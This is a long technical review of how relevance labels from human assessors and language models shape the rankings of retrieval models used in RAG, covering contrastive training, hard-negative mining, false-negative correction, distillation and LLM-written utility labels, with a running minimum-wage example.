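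Parry and colleagues tried to control how assessors interpreted the queries. For three queries on which agreement had been low, medium and high, they gave half the assessors one written description of the searcher's need and the other half a different one. Agreement on the low-agreement query remained much lower than on the other two. They concluded that the ambiguity of the query's wording affected agreement most, whichever description the assessors followed. This finding is tentative because it rests on only three queries.

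Differences over standards are the ones that most plainly involve values, because they concern what deserves a reader's attention. Some are trivial, such as whether a passage may call a goldfish "it". Others are more serious, such as how much weight to give a source's authority, or whether a passage that a beginner can follow should outrank a more exact one. Saracevic reports that children give authority little or no weight when they judge relevance, while university teachers give it a lot. People who know less about a subject also tend to judge relevance more leniently.

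### The case that labels carry values

The argument that labelling involves values starts from the nature of relevance, which Saracevic describes in the other half of the review as a relation. A document is always relevant to something, such as a task, a problem or what a person already knows. Birger Hjørland, an information scientist, makes the purpose explicit by defining something as relevant to a task if it increases the likelihood of achieving the task's goal. Nicolaisen, in *The problem of probability*, rejects this definition because he finds no theory of probability that can support it. But his objection is about likelihood, and a person judging relevance still needs some idea of what the searcher is trying to do.

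People rarely state their purpose in a short query, so someone else has to supply one. The assessors did this for the cerebral palsy query. For the minimum wage query, a document's relevance label may depend on whether the assessor pictures the user as a student or a restaurant owner. If the instructions describe a typical user, whoever wrote them has made this choice for every assessor.

Even when people know the purpose, they can disagree about how to weigh one quality against another. Saracevic found that people judge relevance by a fairly short and similar list of criteria, including a document's topic, quality, recency and clarity, whether its source seems trustworthy, and whether it tells the reader anything new. However, they differ in how much importance they give each one. Dataset builders choose a weighting when they tell assessors what to reward. They do so even if they mention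 only the topic, because the other criteria then count for little.

Google publishes its guidelines for the people who rate its search results. Under these guidelines, raters score separately how well a result meets the searcher's need and how good the page is. Page quality includes the expertise and trustworthiness of the source, and the standard is higher for subjects such as health and money, where bad information can do serious harm. Outsiders can read these guidelines and object to them, which they cannot do with the guidelines behind MS MARCO.

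Such decisions also affect people who had no say in them. Introna and Nissenbaum argued in *Shaping the Web* (2000) that search engines are a political matter because they systematically give some sites prominence over others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Searching Web Equality*, they feared that "popular, wealthy, and powerful sites" would overwhelm the others competing for the ten places on the first page of results. They wanted search engines to disclose their ranking rules. Media scholar Tarleton Gillespie added in *The Relevance of Algorithms* (2014) that there is no independent measure of which results are most relevant, so engineers have to decide which ones look right.

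Introna and Nissenbaum were writing about web search engines, which at the time relied heavily on keywords and links. Their argument extends to labels only if labels influence which passages a retriever returns. If they do, anyone who decides whose need to assume, or which qualities to reward, makes a value judgment that affects what other people read, even if it isn't deliberate or related to party politics. The argument applies only to labels where the need or the standard is open to dispute.

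### Plain answers and stable rankings

Many queries leave little to dispute. The query "barack obama age" has one right answer on any given day, and competent assessors would accept any passage that states it. Even for harder queries, Saracevic found that topic usually plays the primary role in people's judgments. TREC's tests treated relevance as a simple matter of topic for decades and still helped produce much better search systems. The re-annotation studies strengthen this objection. About 95% of pairs of systems stay in the same order when the assessors change, and one would expect more of them to switch if individual assessors' values had a large effect on labels.

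A more general objection is that search systems may not have the influence that the argument requires. *Does Google shape what we know?* argues that search engines only channel attention towards content that others have produced, and that users determine the outcome. Granka (2010) reviewed which early worries about search engines still applied after a decade of technical change, and called for a new approach to measuring diversity online. The claim that users are in control is less convincing for RAG, because someone who reads an assistant's answer may never see the passages that the retriever ranked lower, whereas a search user who dislikes the first result can read the next one.

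The point about plain answers is valid and limits the argument to queries that are open in some way, but it is hard to tell in advance which queries those are. The question about the Paris airport seems to have a plain answer, yet the assessors' agreement on it was close to chance.

Stable rankings are weaker evidence, because they concern which system is better, not which passages it returns. Suppose one assessor labels only the study that found job losses as relevant to the minimum-wage query, and another labels only the study that found few. System A puts both studies in its top two, while system B finds neither. A ranks above B under both assessors' labels, so Kendall's tau is a perfect 1. But a retriever trained on many labels like the first assessor's could learn to put the job-loss study first, and one trained on labels like the second's could learn to put the other study first. An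 assistant that reads only the top passage would then give opposite answers depending on the retriever.

The stable rankings are also averages over many queries. Saracevic describes a 1992 study by Burgin, who used four sets of relevance judgments to evaluate six ways of representing documents on 100 queries. The average results barely differed between the sets, but individual queries showed many noticeable differences. A person who asks an assistant one question gets only the result for that query.

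Rankings are also less stable when only the best documents count. In a 2001 study that Saracevic also covers, Voorhees found that the systems best at finding highly relevant pages were not the same as those best at finding generally relevant ones. When three assessors each chose the best page or pages for a query, their agreement was only 34%. A test that counts only the best documents is closer to the position of an assistant that reads a handful of passages than one that rewards every relevant document found.

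None of these re-annotation studies trained a retriever on the new labels, so they cannot show how much its results would change. Gupta and MacAvaney's simulation comes closer, because their reranker did worse when trained on more narrowly selected labels, but they varied which labels the model saw, not who made them. A direct test would train the same model twice on the same queries and passages, with labels from two groups of assessors, and compare the top few results for each query.

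The outcome would probably depend on whether the groups differ consistently. One assessor's quirks should largely cancel out, like the random errors in MS MARCO's labels, but tendencies shared by a whole group, such as the leniency of people who know little about a subject or the effect of an instruction to favour authoritative sources, would not. Labels are therefore more likely to carry values into a retriever through the choice of assessors and the wording of their instructions than through any one assessor's opinions.

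## How training turns labels into rankings

Developers train a retriever on examples rather than a definition of relevance. Each example has a query, a passage labelled relevant and some passages to treat as irrelevant. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine which embedding a text gets, until the labelled passages score higher than the others. At this step, the model can pick up tendencies that a group of assessors shares.

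### The contrastive loss

A contrastive loss measures how far the model's scores are from what the labels call for, and training changes the weights in the direction that lowers it. The most common version is called InfoNCE. Babakhin, Osmulski and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B*, used it in a plain form to train an Nvidia model that led a multilingual leaderboard in October 2025:

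L = −log [ exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(q, d⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here q is the query, d⁺ is the labelled passage, and each d⁻ is a negative, a passage that training treats as irrelevant. The sum Σ runs over all the negatives. The function s is cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature τ is a small positive number that controls how much a difference in similarity counts. The exponential function, exp, makes every score positive, and log is the natural logarithm.

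The fraction in square brackets is the labelled passage's share of the total. A share of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss grows as the share shrinks.

Some negatives are hard negatives, which developers pick because they resemble a good answer. The others are passages labelled as relevant to other queries in the same batch, the group of examples that the model processes together. In a batch of 128 queries, each query can use the other 127 labelled passages as negatives with little extra computation, because the model has already embedded them. Most of these passages are on unrelated subjects, so they are rarely good answers to the query.

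### Two studies and one label

Suppose an assessor marked the job-loss study as relevant to "does raising the minimum wage cost jobs", and the developer uses the few-losses study as a hard negative. The retriever currently gives the first a similarity of 0.80 and the second 0.78, and the temperature is 0.05. Then:

- exp(0.80/0.05) = exp(16) ≈ 8.89 million
- exp(0.78/0.05) = exp(15.6) ≈ 5.96 million
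- share of the labelled passage = 8.89 / (8.89 + 5.96) ≈ 0.60
- loss = −log 0.60 ≈ 0.51

The model can lower this loss by moving the query closer to the job-loss study and further from the few-losses study. Training pushes each negative away with a strength equal to its share divided by the temperature. For the few-losses study, that is 0.40/0.05, or 8. A passage about eye pressure with a similarity of 0.30 would have a share of only about 0.00003. Training would push the few-losses study away about 15,000 times as hard because it looks much more like a good answer.

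The push weakens as the gap in similarity widens, but it becomes small only when the gap is wide. The gap would have to grow from 0.02 to about 0.23 for the labelled passage to reach a share of 0.99. By then, many weaker passages could rank between the two studies.

Lookalikes matter so much because a low temperature concentrates training on the passages that are hardest to separate. At a temperature of 1, the three passages would have shares of 0.39, 0.38 and 0.23, and training would push the eye-pressure passage away more than half as hard as it pushed the few-losses study.

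Nobody in this example judged the few-losses study to be worse, and the assessor may never have seen it. If the label had been on that study instead, the same arithmetic would have pushed the job-loss study away. One example changes the weights only slightly, so a lasting preference is likely only if many examples change them in the same direction.

### How developers find hard negatives

To find hard negatives, a developer runs each training query through a search system and takes high-ranking passages that have no relevance label. The system may be BM25, a reranker or a dense retriever, including the one being trained. The BGE collection, a widely used set of training data, averages 25 hard negatives and 1.1 labelled passages for each MS MARCO query.

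This procedure searches for passages that answer the query and then labels the ones it finds as irrelevant. A better search system is therefore likely to return more false negatives, which are relevant passages labelled irrelevant. MS MARCO has many unlabelled passages that could become false negatives, since most of the top-ranked ones that Qu and colleagues read were relevant.

Developers accept this because hard negatives improve retrievers. In *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a small retriever's average nDCG@10 rose from 0.504 with one hard negative per query to 0.518 with nine, although the researchers had first corrected many false negatives. Developers can instead have a language model write the negatives, which avoids searching a collection that also contains good answers. *Don't Retrieve, Generate* tested this with four language models, but the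 generated negatives trained a worse retriever than the mined ones.

Hard negatives may even be enough by themselves. Babakhin and colleagues compared four versions of the loss, some of which also used other passages or queries in the batch as negatives. Average scores across 131 tasks ranged from 62.1 to 64.0 out of 100, and the version with only hard negatives scored slightly higher than the rest. The model trained with that version learns what to rank low entirely from the passages most at risk of being false negatives.

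### Rules based on similarity

The cheapest guard is to leave out any negative that scores suspiciously well. Qwen3 Embedding, a family of open models from Alibaba, does this inside the loss. Zhang and colleagues multiply each negative's term by a mask m:

m = 0 if s(q, d⁻) > s(q, d⁺) + 0.1, and otherwise m = 1

The mask also removes exact copies of the labelled passage. Otherwise, it removes only negatives that the model already scores far above the labelled passage. An equally good passage will usually score about the same as the labelled one, so it stays in. In the minimum-wage example, a negative would need a similarity above 0.90 to be removed, so the few-losses study stays in at 0.78 and training pushes it away.

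Babakhin and colleagues used a stricter rule, taken from an earlier Nvidia model. They accepted a negative only if its similarity to the query was below 95% of the labelled passage's. With the labelled passage at 0.80, the limit is 0.76, so the few-losses study would be excluded from the negatives. Training would no longer push it away from the query, though it still would not count as a relevant passage.

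Thakur and colleagues object that a fixed percentage ignores how scores vary from one query to another. A relevant passage that uses unfamiliar vocabulary could score 0.70 and remain a negative, while a misleading passage that would have been a useful negative could score 0.79 and be removed. The scores measure resemblance, but a passage is a false negative if it answers the question.

Rerankers can do better because they process the query and passage together. According to *WebFAQ 2.0* (2026), Qu and colleagues significantly improved retrieval on MS MARCO by using a reranker to remove likely false negatives. But rerankers also learn from these datasets. Thakur and colleagues tested six rerankers on false negatives identified by a large language model. The best found only 52.5% of those in a set of finance questions and 63.8% in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require more than one passage.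 The researchers suspect that training on data with false negatives made the rerankers worse at spotting them.

### Asking a language model to correct the labels

Thakur and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini compare each query's hard negatives with its labelled passages and flag any negatives that also seemed relevant. The stronger GPT-4o then checked the flagged examples. Screening about 680,000 training examples this way cost roughly $3,300.

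MS MARCO has the most labels in this collection and the highest share of examples with false negatives. GPT-4o found at least one false negative in 326,301 of its 485,823 examples, or 67%, although the paper's text gives the figure as 56%. The share was 33% for Natural Questions, 12% for FEVER and 6% for HotpotQA.

The researchers tried three remedies on E5-base, a retriever with 110 million parameters, and tested them on 16 datasets from BEIR, a benchmark of retrieval tasks in different fields. Without correction, the average nDCG@10 was 0.508. Discarding every affected example lowered it to 0.506, while removing only the false negatives raised it to 0.511. Relabelling them as relevant raised it to 0.515. The gain was larger, from 0.425 to 0.445, on the seven datasets from fields that the training data did not cover. A larger retriever also improved, from 0.504 to 0.518 on all 16.

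GPT-4o's corrections were not always right. When asked whether *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur* is a food magazine, it accepted passages about two other food magazines. It did catch a real omission for a question about the year the top professional ice hockey league began. One labelled passage gave the founding date of a single team, while a supposed negative gave the league's correct year, 1917. Three people judged 670 of the query-passage pairs without seeing GPT-4o's decisions, and its agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.39. This is within the range Parry and colleagues found between pairs of academics, 0.34 to 0.47, though the passages were different.

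*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain with an open model, Qwen3-32B. The model copies out the part of each passage that answers the query, or marks the passage as having no answer, and then ranks the extracts. The method relabels a negative as relevant if its extract ranks above the one from the labelled passage, and drops it if its extract ranks lower. Only passages with no answer remain as negatives. On the same test with the same small retriever, the average score rose from 0.508 to 0.521.

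The result depends on which model does the relabelling. When Choi and colleagues used the smaller Qwen3-8B, the average fell to 0.501, below the score with no correction. The smaller model promoted 3.1 negatives per query, against 1.6 for the larger one, and its judgments agreed less with those of human assessors.

*ARHN*'s instructions tell the model to work out the most likely correct answer from its own knowledge and to rank extracts lower if they contradict it. An extract must also rank below the labelled passage if their answers differ, however detailed or apparently correct the extract is. This rule makes sense for a question with one right answer. For a contested one like the minimum-wage question, it would let other passages reporting job losses be labelled relevant but never the study that found few losses, so the first assessor's choice would decide which side could gain more labels.

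The guards would therefore treat the few-losses study quite differently. The scores below are all for E5-base on the 16 BEIR datasets.

| Guard | What would happen to the few-losses study | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Training pushes it away | 0.508 |
| 95% rule | It drops out of the example | 0.511 |
| Relabelling with GPT-4o | It becomes relevant, if GPT-4o accepts it | 0.515 |
| Relabelling by extracted answers (*ARHN*) | It drops out, because its answer differs from the labelled one | 0.521 |

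The highest-scoring method is not the one most likely to label both studies. A developer who chooses by the benchmark average would not notice this, because the average mostly reflects other kinds of queries.

Researchers can also use benchmark scores to decide which datasets stay in the training mix. Thakur and colleagues removed eight of the 15 retrieval datasets in the BGE collection, and the average score on 14 BEIR datasets rose from 0.519 to 0.529. Removing only ELI5, a set of open-ended questions from a Reddit forum, raised it to 0.525. This is a reasonable way to remove noisy data, but it means the people who labelled the benchmark indirectly helped choose whose labels the retriever would learn from.

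### Pre-training, fine-tuning and merging

Human labels usually enter late in training. Developers first train a language model that can already represent text on a very large number of text pairs. For many earlier retrievers, these came from question-and-answer forums and academic papers, where texts were already paired, such as a question with its reply, and no assessor judged them. For Qwen3 Embedding, a language model wrote the queries for about 150 million pairs.

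Supervised fine-tuning follows, with fewer and more carefully chosen examples. Zhang and colleagues used about 7 million labelled pairs from datasets including MS MARCO, Natural Questions and MIRACL, and about 12 million of the machine-written pairs. The two stages use the same loss but differ in whose idea of a matching passage the model learns from.

In the last step, developers merge several saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, into one model by combining their weights. The checkpoints can come from one training run or several. Babakhin and colleagues averaged six checkpoints from runs with different settings and mixtures of data. Merging is meant to produce a model that does well on many kinds of task, but it also makes it harder to trace a particular ranking back to a particular dataset.

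Zhang and colleagues measured how much each part of the training improved their smallest model. On MTEB, a benchmark that covers retrieval and other uses of embeddings, the fully trained model scored 70.7 out of 100 in English. It scored 68.2 without merging and 65.6 without the machine-written pairs. A model trained only on those pairs scored 60.6. The later stages clearly matter, but a model learns a good deal about which texts belong together before it is trained on any assessor's labels.

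### Copying a larger retriever

A developer can also train a small retriever, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. This is distillation, and it often produces a better small model than labels alone. In one common form, the student copies the teacher's scores. For each query, the two models' similarities become shares, as in the contrastive loss, and training reduces the difference between them:

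KL = Σ P_T(d) · log( P_T(d) / P_S(d) )

P_T(d) is the share that the teacher gives to passage d, P_S(d) is the student's, and the sum runs over the candidate passages. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two sets of shares match. According to *Giga-Embeddings* (2026), the recent model KaLM-Embedding-V2 was trained on a weighted mixture of KL and the contrastive loss.

Distillation can undo the damage in the minimum-wage example. Suppose the student gives the job-loss study a share of 0.60 and the few-losses study 0.40, while the teacher gives each 0.50. The divergence is about 0.02, and the student can reduce it by moving the few-losses study closer to the query, whereas the contrastive loss pushed that study away. But if the teacher had learned to favour the job-loss study, the student would learn that preference too, even without labels.

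In experiments by Thakur and colleagues, a student model trained to copy a reranker's scores did about as well on BEIR as one trained on relabelled data (0.514 against 0.515). It did better on a second benchmark, whose test questions came from language models (0.401 against 0.386). Distillation can therefore work as well as correcting the labels, but it replaces the assessor's judgment of each passage with the reranker's score.

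Other developers have the student copy the teacher's embeddings directly. *DistilVDR* (2026) trained a student this way to search images of document pages, using no relevance labels or hard negatives. The paper points out that the method still depends on relevance labels, because the teacher learned from them.

### One teacher, several descendants

In February 2026, Jina AI, part of the search company Elastic, released two small retrievers that learned from a teacher model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B. In *jina-embeddings-v5-text*, Akram, Sturua and colleagues (2026) ran text pairs from more than 300 datasets through both teacher and student. An extra layer converted each student embedding to the same number of dimensions as the teacher's, and the loss for each text was 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two.

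The teacher produces different embeddings depending on an instruction that describes the task. Akram and colleagues gave it the default instruction: "Given a web search query, retrieve relevant passages that answer the query". The student therefore copied the embeddings the teacher produces for finding answers to questions, a task much like the one MS MARCO's assessors had. The default worked poorly for clustering, which groups texts by topic, so the researchers repeated the distillation with an instruction about topics and themes.

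They then froze the student's weights and trained a small add-on for retrieval. This stage used the contrastive loss with labelled passages and hard negatives, but kept the distillation loss so that the model could learn from new labels while staying close to the teacher. Jina AI's announcement, *jina-embeddings-v5-text* (2026), compares these methods on English retrieval. Combining the two losses gave an nDCG@10 of 0.601. Imitating the teacher through distillation alone scored 0.586, higher than the 0.543 from learning directly from labels through contrastive training alone.

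Jina's student model was therefore trained indirectly on some relevance judgments that assessors made for Microsoft in 2016. Those judgments helped train Qwen3-Embedding-4B, and the student learned to copy that model's embeddings a decade later. The larger of Jina's two models is now the default in the company's embedding service, and Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* lists it as the company's main recommendation for RAG. A developer who reads only the student's training data would miss the labels used to train its teacher.

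The same teacher family has influenced retrievers in other languages. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish model trained to imitate Qwen3-Embedding-8B. This raised its average nDCG@10 on ten retrieval datasets from 0.24 to 0.59, before any later training on labels. *Parameter-Efficient Retrievers for Polish and European Languages* (2026) states that one aim is to preserve the teacher's "ranking behavior."

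These results do not show how closely a student's rankings match its teacher's on contested questions. Two retrievers can have the same benchmark score and still rank different minimum-wage studies first, and a student's own fine-tuning may change the order. A direct test would give the teacher and student the same contested questions and compare the top few passages each returns.

A model can also influence a retriever's rankings without serving as its teacher model. Babakhin and colleagues used Qwen3-Embedding-8B as one of two models that picked hard negatives for Nvidia's retriever, so it helped determine which passages that retriever learned to rank low. Jina's and Nvidia's models learned partly from the same source, so a developer who tries both won't get fully independent rankings.

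## Relevance labels written by language models

Thakur and colleagues used GPT-4o to correct MS MARCO's relevance labels, which people had made for other people's questions. Some developers give language models a larger role, using them to write the query that a passage is supposed to answer, decide which of the assessors' labels to throw out, or pick the passages that would help them write an answer.

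### A query for every passage

For Qwen3 Embedding, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba chose the documents first and then had Qwen3-32B, one of the Qwen3 language models, write queries to match, whereas Bing's users typed their questions before anyone looked for passages. The documents came from the multilingual text used to train those models.

For each document, a retrieval model first finds the five best-matching characters in Persona Hub, a library of descriptions of imagined people. Qwen3-32B chooses the character most likely to be interested in the document, then a type of question that character might ask (such as a keyword search, a request for a summary or a yes-or-no question) and a difficulty level (high school, university or PhD). In a second request, Qwen3-32B writes a query from the character's perspective, in a set language and length, that "can be used to retrieve" the document.

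A language model given a study that found few job losses from a higher minimum wage might choose to write a yes-or-no question from a restaurant owner, such as "does raising the minimum wage cost jobs". The study then counts as relevant because the model wrote the query for it, even though nobody has compared it with other passages. The model could write much the same query for a study that did find job losses, which would give a second training example with the opposite answer. In principle, this method can label both sides of a dispute, roughly in proportion to how often each appears in the documents. By contrast, MS MARCO's assessors could stop at the first passage that gave them an answer.

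Zhang and colleagues added the characters to make the queries more varied and realistic, but nobody observed the searchers these characters represent. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (Mohtadi and Demartini, 2026) cites earlier research in which machine-written queries differed from human ones in style and length.

Some of the model's roughly 150 million pairs were for other tasks, such as classifying texts or matching translations. Zhang and colleagues picked the 12 million for fine-tuning by drawing pairs at random and keeping those whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.7. This threshold probably discards some good pairs that the embedding model doesn't place close together, such as a question in everyday words and a technical passage that answers it.

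Training on machine-written examples raises average scores, but unevenly across tasks. In *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025), two Llama models each wrote about 500,000 training examples, including the queries, the relevant texts and many of the hard negatives. Adding the larger Llama's examples raised one embedding model's average on the MTEB benchmark from 65.4 to 66.9 out of 100. The researchers also trained models on all 16 combinations of four kinds of machine-written example and found no significant improvement on most of the benchmark's tasks. Examples that paired a short text with a long one, the usual shape of a query and a passage, raised scores by 0.27 points on reranking tasks but lowered them by 1.34 points on judging whether sentences are similar.

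### Filtering the assessors' labels

*Gemini Embedding* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google embedding model that began as a copy of the Gemini language model. Gemini also prepared much of its training data. It wrote queries for web passages, then rated the results so the researchers could drop poor ones, such as queries that no real person would type.

Lee and colleagues also used Gemini to check examples that people had labelled, after noticing that many retrieval datasets contained wrong labels for both relevant and irrelevant passages. They gave Gemini a few sample assessments of data quality and removed the training examples it rated as poor.

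They tested this filter on MIRACL, whose assessors had read and judged each candidate passage. Training on the filtered data raised the average score across 18 languages from 59.8 to 63.7. The Russian score rose from 62.6 to 64.8, the English score barely changed, and scores in a few other languages fell slightly. MIRACL's test questions also have human labels, so removing some human judgments from the training data helped the retriever match other human judgments, not just Gemini's.

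An average score cannot show whether the discarded labels were mistakes or reflected less common readings of a query. For the dysarthria query, a filter that favored the medical reading could remove labels based on the family member's reading as errors, and the average might still rise.

Gemini's scores also determined the hard negatives. Lee and colleagues trained a first version of the retriever without hard negatives and used it to find the nearest passages to each query. Gemini scored each passage in two ways, by grading its relevance and by estimating how likely the query was, given the passage. They merged the two rankings and found that the passage in last place made the best hard negative. For the minimum-wage query, both studies would probably score well, and a passage on the history of wage laws might come last. In that case, training would not push the few-losses study away from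 the query, whereas the mask in Qwen3 Embedding would allow that.

Gemini supplied the retriever's starting weights and some of its queries, filtered its human labels, and selected its hard negatives. If Gemini tends to favour some kinds of passage, the retriever could pick up that tendency at any of these points, though Lee and colleagues did not set out to measure this.

*Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google again used Gemini to improve the training data for the next version of its model, but does not state whether, or how often, Gemini filtered or overruled human labels. It illustrates the improvement only on three programming tasks, where machine-written examples raised the average score from 73.0 to 86.3. Most of that gain came from one task, whose score rose from 57.9 to 92.3.

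### From relevance to usefulness

A utility label records whether a passage helped a language model to produce a good answer. One of the methods behind this idea, REPLUG, starts from questions with known answers. A language model receives the question with one passage at a time, and the developer records how likely the model is to produce the correct answer. Training then pulls the retriever's scores towards these likelihoods. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Utility-Focused Annotation*, write the objective as:

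KL(U‖R) = Σ U(d) · log( U(d) / R(d) )

R(d) is the share the retriever gives passage d, and U(d) is the share d gets when the passages are compared by how likely they make the correct answer. This is the divergence used in distillation, with the answering model as the teacher.

For the question about when the top professional ice hockey league began (1917), one passage might give the league's founding year, another a team's founding year, and a third the rules. The answering model's shares for these passages might be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the retriever's are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 because the passage about the team resembles the question more closely. The divergence is then about 0.34. The retriever can reduce it to zero by raising the first passage's share to 0.7 and lowering the other two to 0.2 and 0.1.

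REPLUG needs people to write the correct answers, but not to mark passages. To avoid needing human-written answers as well, Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Baidu had the model write its own.

Researchers used language models to label passages for 491,007 MS MARCO queries. Each query came with 31 passages in shuffled order, including the one a human assessor had marked as relevant and a set of hard negatives. The main labelling model, Qwen2.5-32B, first selected the relevant passages, processing up to 16 at a time, and drafted a short answer from them. It then selected the passages that were useful for producing that answer. In another version, it ranked the passages by usefulness and the researchers kept the top tenth.

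The model labeled an average of 6.2 passages per query relevant and 2.9 useful, and the ranking version kept one. The passage that the human assessor had marked was kept 93% of the time in the relevance step, 85% in the usefulness step and 72% in the ranking. The model thus often agreed with the assessor but usually accepted other passages too.

Zhang and colleagues put the computing cost at $339 and estimate that human labeling would have cost $1.37 million, at nine cents for each of the 31 passages per query. This comparison overstates the savings, because MS MARCO's assessors saw only about ten passages per query and did not have to judge each one. REPLUG would have cost about $45,000, nearly all of it for the written answers.

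### How far the machine labels replaced human ones

The researchers trained the same retriever on different sets of labels. The table gives results for the version in which the model selected useful passages. The last column is the share of Natural Questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly from the retriever's top five passages.

| Training labels | MS MARCO, reciprocal rank | TREC 2019, nDCG@10 | 14 BEIR datasets, nDCG@10 | Correct answers |
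|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.386 | 0.682 | 0.431 | 42.8% |
| REPLUG | 0.338 | 0.655 | 0.384 | 41.1% |
| Utility labels from Qwen2.5 | 0.353 | 0.680 | 0.453 | 44.4% |
| Utility labels, then 20% of the human labels | 0.382 | 0.696 | 0.447 | 43.4% |
| Utility labels, then all the human labels | 0.393 | 0.705 | 0.442 | 43.7% |

On MS MARCO's own test questions, a retriever trained only on the machine labels did worse than one trained on the human labels. Further training on a fifth of the human labels closed most of the gap, and further training on all of them gave a better retriever than human labels alone.

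The gap almost disappears on the TREC questions, which have much fuller labels. These questions come from the same pool of Bing queries as MS MARCO's, so unfamiliar subject matter cannot explain the difference. Models trained on human labels probably get part of their advantage on MS MARCO from learning which passages its assessors tended to mark, rather than which passages answer the question. The TREC set has only 43 queries, but the scores on the 54 queries from 2020 are just as close (0.716 for human labels, 0.710 for machine labels).

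In other fields the machine labels did better, and adding human labels lowered the average score. Some of this gain may come from the number of passages labeled rather than from the focus on usefulness. Human labels usually mark only one good passage per query and leave the rest as false negatives, whereas Qwen2.5 selected an average of 2.9 useful passages. Keeping only about one per query lowered the BEIR average from 0.453 to 0.439, which was still above the score for human labels. Thakur and colleagues also found that their corrections helped most in unfamiliar fields.

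Human and machine labels do not combine well in a single training run. Mixing 20% of the human labels with the machine labels gave a reciprocal rank of 0.332, worse than machine labels alone. Training on the machine labels first and then on the same human labels gave 0.382, presumably because the human labels had more influence when they came last.

These results still depend on people, because the 31 candidates always included the passage a human assessor had marked as relevant, so the model always had at least one good passage to find. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a real labelling project might not have such a pool. The method might therefore give poorer results for a company with a new collection and no labels, which is the case they recommend it for.

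### When the model that answers also judges

In these experiments, usefulness was a better training target than relevance for RAG. Retrievers trained on the passages Qwen2.5 chose as useful scored 0.353 on MS MARCO, against 0.335 for those trained on the passages it chose as relevant. Qwen2.5's labels also helped Llama answer questions, so they were useful to more than one model.

But the change of target also changes which passages count as good. Under REPLUG, a passage gets a high share by making the reference answer more likely. A passage that casts doubt on that answer makes it less likely, while an irrelevant passage has little effect, so training will tend to rank the irrelevant passage higher.

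REPLUG teaches the retriever to avoid passages that make the reference answer less likely. This is sensible for a question with one right answer, because such passages are usually misleading. For the minimum-wage question, whether it is sensible depends on who wrote the reference answer. If that answer is that job losses are close to nil, the retriever would learn to avoid the summary by Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez, whose objections to how Cengiz and colleagues counted jobs make the answer less likely. A reader deciding how far to trust the answer might need that passage more than any other.

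The method of Zhang and colleagues leaves more room for disagreement, because the model drafts its answer after looking at several passages. If the draft answer is that economists disagree, both studies support it. If the draft takes a side, the instruction to find passages useful for generating that answer favours the same side. The instruction also refers to "a correct, reasonable, and perfect answer", which assumes that there is one. The ranking version would usually keep only one passage, so it could drop one of the studies even when the draft is balanced.

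All of this follows from how the methods work, but the published results do not measure it. The nearest evidence comes from Touché, the BEIR dataset that tests retrieval of arguments. A retriever trained on utility labels scored 0.285 on nDCG@10 there, and one trained on human labels scored 0.242, so utility labels did no harm by this measure. BM25, which was trained on neither, scored 0.442. But nDCG@10 rewards a retriever for finding relevant arguments, not for finding arguments on both sides.

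### Too generous or too strict

Most research on whether a model's relevance labels can replace a person's uses the TREC questions from 2019 and 2020. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On TREC's four-point scale, the models graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than TREC's assessors had, and 5% to 12% lower. They rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top grade but often called it somewhat relevant.

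The models' overall agreement with the TREC assessors was not unusually poor. On yes-or-no labels for the 2019 questions, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.25 to 0.42. The academics who redid the judging for Parry and colleagues had a kappa of about 0.3 with the same assessors, though on a different selection of passages. But the academics tended to give lower grades than the assessors, while the models gave higher ones, so the two sets of labels can push a retriever in opposite directions despite their similar agreement with the original.

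The models' confidence did not help identify their errors, because they assigned nearly the same probability to their chosen grade whether it was right or wrong. For one model, that probability averaged 0.99 on irrelevant passages it had judged relevant. When asked which of two passages was better, the models changed their answer in 24% to 45% of comparisons after the passages swapped places. When a model gave the same answer in both orders, it agreed with the human grades in 85% to 93% of cases.

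Stronger models can err the other way. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) used Wikipedia articles that people had judged for INEX, an earlier series of search evaluations. The table gives the 2009 results. The irrelevant articles are those that search systems had ranked highly.

| Model | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 30% |
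| GPT-4.1-mini | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 81% |

Llama would label many irrelevant texts as relevant in a training set, while GPT-4o-mini would miss many relevant ones. GPT-4o-mini also made the first check when Thakur and colleagues corrected MS MARCO. If it is as strict with short passages as with whole articles, many false negatives never reached GPT-4o for the second check.

### The right label for the wrong reason

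INEX's assessors had also highlighted the relevant parts of each article, so Saha and colleagues could check whether a model would select the same text. They gave each model six worked examples and asked it to copy out the relevant parts of articles that people had judged relevant.

With one set of examples, GPT-4.1-mini found 72% of the text that people had highlighted in the 2009 articles, and 62% of what it picked was highlighted text. Llama's selections overlapped less with the highlights, partly because it copied too much. With another set of examples, Llama returned more than half of the article in 81% of cases. Both models were less precise when the relevant text was scattered across several places, and Llama did poorly when the relevant text was only a small part of a long article.

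A model and a person can therefore both accept a document, but because of different sentences. The label doesn't show which sentences it was based on, so a retriever trained on it could learn to connect the query with the wrong ones. The risk is probably smaller for the short passages common in RAG than for entire Wikipedia articles.

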